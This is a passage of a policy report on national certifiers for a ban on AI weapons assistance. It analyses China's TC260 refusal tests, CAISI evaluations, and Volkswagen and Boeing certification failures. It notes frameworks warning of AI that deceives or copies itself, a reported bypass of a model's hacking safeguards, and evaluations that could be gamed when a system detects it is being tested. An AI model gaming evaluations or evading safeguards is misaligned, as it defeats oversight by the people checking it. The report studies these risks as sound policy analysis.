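1. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords that signal risky content, and three banks of test questions. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky content. The other two have at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

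2. It checks its training data. People read at least 4,000 random items, and 96% must be free of "illegal and unhealthy" information. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and there the figure is 98%.

3. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 random questions from the main bank, and software does the same. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.

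4. It puts at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks to the model, which must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of the others. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by refusing to talk about China.

5. It files with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. If the national office accepts the filing, the company must display the model's name and filing number to users.

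6. It organises another in-house assessment after any important update to the model.

TC260-003 let a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report, though one person could sign in two roles. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing companies' models themselves with batches of questions, many on political subjects, and that one company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation.

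By 31 October 2026, China had accepted filings for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that call a filed model directly, a lighter procedure than filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 748 services, so the regulator accepted 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. It accepted 133 of these in September and October.

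No institute could run a serious weapons test on 133 services in two months. At the 20 chemist-days per model assumed earlier for Norland, the chemistry tests alone would take 2,660 chemist-days. A certifier would have to focus on the underlying models, which are far fewer because many services adapt a model that another developer trained.

### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each type of risk in the main bank.

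| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
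| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and three-quarters of them concern the first two groups. No type is specifically about weapons, but an assessor could still test for a nerve agent recipe, since it would presumably count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or "other content prohibited by laws". The company also chooses the subjects of the remaining 870 questions, and could devote all or none of them to weapons.

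Even an assessor who did ask about weapons might pass a dangerous model, because the standard averages all the risks together. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions are about chemical and biological weapons. A random 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave real help on all 25 and answered everything else properly would score 97.5% and pass easily. The refusal test is stricter but has the same flaw. If 20 of the 500 questions are about weapons, a random 300 would contain about 12 of them, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the questions.

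A weapons test would therefore need its own, much stricter pass mark. A model that gave no dangerous answers to 300 weapons questions could still have a true rate of about 1%, roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Chinese rules make repeated attempts harder. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Five attempts at a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of success. Under the 2025 standard, the provider chooses how many such entries trigger these measures.

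The standard applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't pass this part by relying on a separate filter. But the model keeps the refusals it learned in training, and the standard doesn't require testing a version with reduced safeguards. A pass shows that the model usually declines to help. This is less useful in China than it would be in the United States because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove the refusals. The filing covers only the service that the company runs.

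The company also writes the questions used to assess its model. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and doesn't seem to require a different bank for the assessment. The standard's drafters included Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei, all of which sell or publish AI models. Companies help write technical standards in most countries, but most of those standards don't determine whether a rival state believes a country's assurances about AI and nerve agents.

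A weapons certifier could usefully copy one part of the regime by using a bank of harmless chemistry and biology questions to check that a developer hadn't met the limit by making its model useless to pharmacists.

### Where Chinese policy deals with weapons

TC260-003 told companies to watch for the risk that AI might write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It also mentioned AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It set no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

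TC260 covers such dangers more fully in a separate series, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. It released the second on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The state newspaper China Daily quotes the framework's reasoning that training data often include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Without effective controls, extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn about such weapons and even to design, make and use them. Western institutes have similar concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counted the treatment of CBRN misuse and a method for grading risks among the framework's significant advances. It also noted the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on the content that AI produces.

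Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work and its technical centre took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. Chinese law professor Wen Yuheng, quoted in OhmyNews' Korean opinion piece *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, says the framework puts new emphasis on AI agents because what they compute online now affects the physical world.

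According to the same Korean piece, the framework covers the catastrophic risks that preoccupy American politicians, as well as ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls that cut off AI supplies. Negotiators would have to separate the weapons risks from the rest, because the United States is unlikely to sign an agreement that treats its own chip controls as an AI safety risk.

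The frameworks are guidance, so they don't add a weapons test to the filing system. Chinese officials are fairly open about gaps in testing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed to add regular professional testing of safety guardrails, among other things (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an approach that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks with questions the company had never seen would do a lot to fix the problem of companies writing their own tests.

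### Weapons tests outside the filing system

The best-known Chinese tests come from researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking and help with biological and chemical weapons. It sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could deploy green models routinely, but yellow models would need stronger protections and red models would require a halt to development or deployment.

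No model reached the red zone for any risk, and none reached yellow for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and they wanted more detailed study before drawing firmer conclusions. This was sensible because the tests measured only knowledge, but developers have since replaced the models of mid-2025 several times.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the underlying framework, began publishing regular risk scores in November 2025. The scores cover biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, for models from leading Chinese and Western companies. So China has people who can run the quick tests that AISI and CAISI run. The laboratory also helped draft TC260-003. But a bad score from either organisation doesn't by itself stop a company from filing.

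The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 around the time of the AI summit in Paris. Other members include Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association mainly represents Chinese experts in discussions abroad and leaves testing to its members, so it is a poor candidate for certifier but a useful intermediary. For example, if China and the United States wanted to compare secret tests on the same open-weight models, the association could find the Chinese scientists without involving the internet regulator.

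### The filing system as a certifier

The Cyberspace Administration has much more power over companies than AISI or CAISI. A developer can't opt out if it wants to offer a public chatbot in China, and the Measures require it to explain its training data and algorithms if regulators ask. Officials have also shown they will make a company try again.

The Measures leave a large gap in coverage because they exempt research, development and industrial uses that don't offer a service to the public in China. A company could use a dangerous model internally for a year, or supply it to the army, without filing anything. The exemption is reasonable in a law about what the public reads, but in a ban on AI weapons assistance it would exclude some of the models that rivals fear most.

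The regulator publishes little that would help an outsider judge its work. It announces which services have completed filing, but not their scores or which services failed, so outsiders can infer very little from the absence of reported failures. CSET (2025) says China has also become less open about the standards, often publishing them late. For instance, GB/T 45654-2025 appeared on the committee's website on 30 June 2025, more than two months after it was officially issued. CSET also doubts how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

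The Cyberspace Administration could not easily defy the country's leaders either. It is the same organisation as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the official notice of filings carries both names. The aims in Article 1 of the Measures include promoting the healthy development of generative AI and protecting national security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Local governments take the first aim seriously. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the capital's 200-odd filed models as an achievement, and the city offers companies one-to-one help with filing, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

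The Chinese government worries about chatbots insulting heroic martyrs, and it has even more reason to stop them from explaining nerve agents to its own citizens. Its control of companies would help. Its incentive is weaker when a foreigner downloads a Chinese model and uses it abroad. A rival government would also consider that no independent court or opposition party in China is likely to expose a false certificate.

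### What a rival would need from China, and from the United States

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The ministry argues that no country can solve the problem alone. That position is compatible with outside checks on Chinese certificates, but Guo didn't offer any.

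| What the other side would need | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of models | Compulsory filing, but only of public services | No compulsory list |
| A limit on uplift | None in the filing standard | None; the NSA's secret hacking threshold doesn't bar a release |
| Weapons tests with safeguards off | Not part of the filing standard | CAISI often gets suitable copies, if developers agree |
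| Power to stop a model | Yes, for public services | CAISI has none |
| Publication of failures | Only successful filings | CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing assessments in June 2026 |

China could close some of its gaps quickly. TC260 could add a weapons appendix to the standard, with a separate pass mark and a requirement to test each model with its refusals trained away. The Cyberspace Administration could then refuse any service that failed. Covering in-house models would require amending the Measures, which the government can do without a contested vote in parliament. The United States has more testing experience, but Congress would need to pass a law before CAISI could require any developer to submit a model.

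China could easily change its rules, which is also a reason to distrust them. It could drop the weapons appendix as quietly as it dropped the sentence about biological and chemical weapons. A treaty would have to specify the test and require notice of any change. American rules would need the same protection, because an informal White House request was enough to interrupt AISI's access to new models.

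Outsiders can test China's open-weight models, and a certificate that contradicted their results would embarrass Beijing within weeks. Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. Beijing would therefore have to rely more on trust to accept an American certificate than Washington would to accept a Chinese one, even though the American system has more experience with weapons testing. That could change if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models.

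## Certifiers whose governments back national AI companies

The American and Chinese governments both want their own AI companies to win, so a certifier in either country would sometimes have to issue a verdict its government didn't want. A finding of prohibited uplift could take a model off the market and frighten the developer's investors. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the Chinese developer's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. If a failed certificate cut that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $6.5 billion, about 60 times the company's 2025 revenue.

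### What each government has at stake

CAISI's mandate is to test for weapons risks, serve the AI industry and resist foreign regulation of it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also tells the centre to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". If CAISI certified compliance with a ban on AI weapons assistance, it would have to apply an international rule to the same companies it is supposed to protect from foreign rules.

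The US government is also a customer. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for the largest of these companies, but the armed forces would lose a useful tool if one of the companies' models failed certification.

In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." A CAISI director who failed an American model would be slowing an American company in that race.

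Britain has less to lose because few of the leading developers are British-owned. But its October 2026 budget put an extra £120 million for AISI in the same package as £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies (HM Treasury). The trade association techUK had lobbied for more AISI funding and more public procurement from smaller technology firms. Companies may want this funding because they value good testing, but a tester whose budget depends partly on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

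The British government has also signed non-binding agreements with three developers whose models AISI tests. Anthropic's, from February 2025, covers the use of its models in public services. OpenAI's, from July 2025, covers possible investment in British data centres, and Google DeepMind's, from December 2025, includes an automated laboratory for materials science. If AISI failed one of their models, ministers might worry about losing the developer's investment as well as AISI's access to its next model.

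In the EU, the conflict is most obvious with France and Mistral. France's public investment bank owns shares in the company, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models. In February 2025 President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In late 2023, after lobbying by Mistral and others, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's planned rules for the most capable models with self-regulation. The Act kept binding rules, which suggests that a company's supporters find it harder to control 27 governments than a single government.

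The Chinese state invests more directly. In early 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, and city government funds have invested in Z.ai. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. The committee wants an American alternative, so it has a reason to stress the threat. If it is right, a Chinese certifier that failed a popular open-weight model would harm China's foreign policy as well as the model's developer.

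### How CAISI has tested Chinese models

CAISI's work is the best evidence of how national interest affects testing. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI has compared them with American models.

| Chinese model and date of report | American models on the same tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
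| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind GPT-5 at hacking, but the best of all on one mathematics test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind, but usually cheaper than a similar American model |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | About as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Leading closed models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 |

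CAISI's methods look mostly fair. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. In the GLM-5.2 tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%. It has also published results favorable to Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek's lower costs and Kimi K2 Thinking's higher score than GPT-5 on a mathematics test.

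To combine benchmarks, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. On CAISI's rescaled version of *θ*, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

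A tester can still influence such a score honestly through its choice of tests. DeepSeek nearly matched the leading American models in mathematics but fell well behind in hacking and abstract reasoning, and CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found a widening gap between the two countries, whereas an independent index showed a fairly steady one. Both findings could be correct, but the parties to a ban would need to agree on the tests before any model is tested.

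CAISI's safeguard tests were less even. It tested the American models through the companies' online services, with their filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its service. CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. Testing without those filters is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai is more careless than OpenAI with its own customers. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, although CAISI scored the answers only for compliance and detail, not accuracy.

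The politicians who oversee CAISI have used its results to promote American AI. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Senator Ted Budd, asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, praised its work for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd). But a certifier would have to interpret the same results differently. The American model Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of exploiting software flaws and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so if a ban covered hacking, Mythos Preview would be much more likely to break it.

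The timing of publication also favours American companies. The reported June halt to CAISI's publications had at least two exceptions, both about Chinese models: the GLM-5.2 assessment, dated 8 July, and the first Kimi K3 results, which came out on 23 July.

The Kimi K3 results count somewhat in CAISI's favor, though. That week the White House accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of copying Anthropic's best model, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions (The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026)). An alarming result would have strengthened the case for restricting Chinese models, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the leading American ones and noted that the practice network lacked active defenders. Joint authorship also makes it harder for one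 government to distort a report's findings.

American models have therefore undergone most of the same tests, but CAISI hasn't published a full assessment devoted to one. None of the five reports measured weapons uplift in people. CAISI could do much to reassure foreign governments by publishing a report on a leading American model in the format it used for GLM-5.2, including the biology results.

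### A government hostile to its own company

A certifier's government may also want one of its own companies to fail. According to SAN, the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. After this dispute, Collin Burns was removed from CAISI in April, and the Commerce Department issued an order in June barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order, he said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

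The Commerce Department may have had good reasons for its June order, since Anthropic's models were unusually good at hacking. But another government couldn't easily tell how much of the order was about safety and how much was about the quarrel.

Noisy measurements would make it easy for a certifier to favour or punish a company without lying. Suppose Norland's ban allows 5 points of uplift, and each trial has a margin of error of several points. A model from the government's favourite developer scores 6 points, and the certifier attributes the excess to chance. A model from a developer that has annoyed the defence ministry scores 4, and the certifier orders another trial, which delays the model's launch by three months. A rule set in advance for when to repeat a trial would prevent both decisions.

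A company that thinks a certifier has failed it unfairly can go to court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic's draft bill would add protection by barring every part of the government except a federal judge from halting a model (CNA). The bill would not stop a government from going easy on a company, because the Commerce Department could choose never to ask the judge to halt its model.

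### How German approval missed Volkswagen's cheating

Car regulation offers an example of a country certifying an important national company. Before 2020, an EU country's approval of a car was valid across the EU, and the other members had little power to challenge it. Volkswagen got many of its approvals from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which answers to the transport ministry. The state of Lower Saxony held, and still holds, a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares.

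The carmakers paid testing firms to run the emissions tests in laboratories, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and turned the pollution controls up. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

The people who uncovered this had no stake in Volkswagen. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars carrying portable emissions-measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulator then ran its own tests and found that a Volkswagen recall hadn't fixed the problem. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels.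 About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that national authorities had relied on the laboratory tests and hadn't looked for such software. The German authority was more aggressive with a foreign carmaker. In 2016 it reported that a Fiat appeared to reduce its pollution controls after 22 minutes. The standard test lasts about 20. Italy, which had approved the car, defended it, and Germany couldn't overrule that approval.

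Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Each country must also test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before. Germany registers about 2.8 million new cars a year, so it must run at least 70 tests. The home authority still issues the approval, but an outside authority can now show that the approval was wrong and act on that finding.

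The parties to a ban on AI weapons assistance could copy this by letting each other test released models through ordinary accounts, so that neither the developer nor the model could distinguish inspectors' questions from other users'. This would work less well than it does for cars, because portable equipment gives a reading the same day, while a laboratory trial of how much a model helps people make weapons takes months, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

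### What Boeing's employees checked for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, when Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus. The FAA met the nuclear rule that a regulator shouldn't promote its industry, at least on paper, because Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996. But it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. The programme had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

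The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and had considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. Boeing had a financial reason to play MCAS down, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX.

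In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, for example over protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

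China grounded the MAX one day after the second crash, the EU two days after, and the FAA three days after. China and the EU were right to ground it, though an American might have suspected their motives because both had aircraft makers competing with Boeing. European regulators then did their own review instead of accepting the FAA's, and let the MAX fly again two months after the FAA did.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and forbids the company to interfere with those employees. A body that certifies compliance with a ban on AI weapons assistance will also depend on developers' own tests, because it can't repeat them all. The law would therefore need to require developers' staff to report bad results directly to the certifier, and other countries would need the power to keep a model out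 of their own markets while they investigated.

### When a state would fail its own company

Defenders of national certifiers can reply that a government doesn't want terrorists to use its own company's model against its own citizens. Its self-interest should therefore make it honest, at least some of the time. In a simple version of the argument, a government that cares only about its own country will fail a model if

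$$r\,s\,H + q\,F > B$$

where *r* is the extra chance of an attack if the model stays on sale, *H* is the harm the attack would do, and *s* is the share of that harm that falls at home. *B* is what the country loses by failing the model, *q* is the chance that other states expose a false certificate, and *F* is the penalty they would impose.

Suppose failing Norland's best model would cost the country £2 billion, while keeping it on sale would add a 3% chance of an attack that would do £100 billion of harm, half of it in Norland. The expected harm is £3 billion worldwide but only £1.5 billion in Norland, so Norland would rather pass the model. If passing it also carried a 20% chance of exposure, with a £5 billion penalty, the expected cost to Norland would rise to £2.5 billion, more than the cost of failing the model.

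If a month's delay and £100 million of work on the safeguards would remove the danger, Norland would choose the repair even without a treaty. This is probably the usual case for models that developers keep on their own servers. The conflict is much worse when no comparable repair is available, as with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or when the dangerous skill, such as hacking, is what makes the model valuable.

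The share of the harm that Norland would suffer also depends on the weapon. A contagious pathogen released abroad may well spread to Norland, so its government has a strong reason to be strict about biological weapons. A nerve agent released in a foreign city would do little direct harm in Norland.

A minister with two years left in office may also give less weight to an attack that could come at any time in the next ten. If the risk is spread evenly, only a fifth of the 3% falls within the minister's term, while the company would complain immediately. Volkswagen's emissions endangered Germans and the Boeing 737 MAX endangered Americans, but that was not enough to make either country's regulator act first.

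## Which state certifies a multinational developer's model

Norland's imaginary developers all belong to Norland, so it is clear which state should certify them. It is less clear which state should certify Google DeepMind. The company began in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research team based in California. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also based in California. Staff in both places work on Gemini, the group's main family of models. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest Gemini model across several data centres, and it offers Gemini in well over 100 countries. Both AISI and CAISI test Google DeepMind's models under voluntary agreements, but neither is accountable to other governments for those models.

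### Five possible rules

| Rule | State responsible for a Gemini model | Gap or double claim | How a developer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Britain, or the United States if the rule looks at the whole group | Both states claim the model, or each leaves it to the other | Move the head office on paper and leave the staff where they are |
| Place of development | Britain, the United States and anywhere else with engineers on the project | Several states each see part of the work | Finish the model in a lenient country |
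| Place of training | Whichever countries have the data centres | A country that only rents out chips may know nothing about the model | Train the next version elsewhere |
| Ownership | The United States | Some developers have no controlling owner | Sell or rearrange the shares |
| Market | Almost every country | Dozens of verdicts on a released model, and none on an in-house one | Leave the strict markets |

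The headquarters rule is easy to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no foreign parent. For Gemini, it depends on whether "developer" means Google DeepMind in London or its parent company in California. A badly drafted treaty could leave Britain and the United States each assuming that the other was certifying Gemini.

If the state where a model was developed certified it, the certifier could question the engineers. But a team in London may design a model that colleagues in California train to refuse dangerous requests, and no formula can divide responsibility between the two teams.

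Training is easier to locate. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Nobody can hide or quickly move a site of that size. But a developer could train a model in a strict country, then use far fewer chips to retrain it on virology data in a lax one.

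Belfield describes national rules that cover both training on a state's territory and training by companies headquartered there. A British developer couldn't escape British rules by renting chips abroad, but Britain and the United States would both be responsible for a model it trained in Iowa. Like Trager and colleagues, he would have an international agency certify each country's regulatory system. Countries that failed would not get advanced chips, which would discourage small states from offering themselves as havens.

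Assigning certification to the owner's home state is straightforward for Google DeepMind, which Alphabet wholly owns, but less so for Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google both have minority stakes.

The market rule gives a state leverage over foreign companies, but those companies can leave its market. In 2024 Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model excluded people and companies based in the EU. Anyone elsewhere could still download those versions, including someone planning an attack in Europe.

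### The American order of June 2026

Governments are already testing models without a treaty on which state should certify them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. American and British government testers had both examined Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had found a way past them that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

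Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. This covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

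The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that export law lets the department send them about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The United States could therefore already use such letters to enforce a ban on AI weapons assistance, although this one relied on other grounds.

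Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreigner.

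It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A user in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally wasn't an export. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

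On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter, which CAISI tested. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

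Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He therefore didn't concede that the department had lacked the power to restrict the models' export, and it could try to do so again.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If the company's own evidence is right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost no uplift over tools already on sale, and a certifier applying a weapons-uplift ban would have had no reason to fail Fable 5 because of it.

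A similar order would be even more awkward for Google DeepMind. American export rules generally cover technology that is in the United States or was made there, so they might well cover a Gemini model trained in Iowa. The order could then require British engineers in London to get an American licence to use a model they had helped to build.

### Other claims across borders

Since 19 November the United States has also regulated how some foreign data centres use American chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country on an American list. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by creating a subsidiary in Singapore. The National Law Review's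 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the computing limit as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The same rule formally abolished an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States thus has detailed published rules on who may use its chips but has controlled access to models by letter or request. An official said the September request to keep new models from AISI was made "because they're American companies," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

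The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Google therefore can't avoid the AI Office by training Gemini in Iowa or managing it from London. China's 2023 Measures also apply to foreign AI services, which regulators can have blocked for breaking Chinese rules.

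The American and European claims could conflict. If the US government issued another order like June's for a model already on sale in Europe, the developer could face an EU fine for refusing to let the AI Office test it and an American penalty for allowing the test without a licence. Anthropic didn't face this problem in June because the AI Office's powers didn't take effect until August.

### Aircraft, banks and ships

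Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, each type of aircraft has a lead authority, called the state of design, which is the state with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design. It approves the type, and the country where an airline registers a plane then certifies that plane. If cracks appear in a wing, the country of registration reports them to the state of design, which must send the necessary safety instructions to the other countries that register the type.

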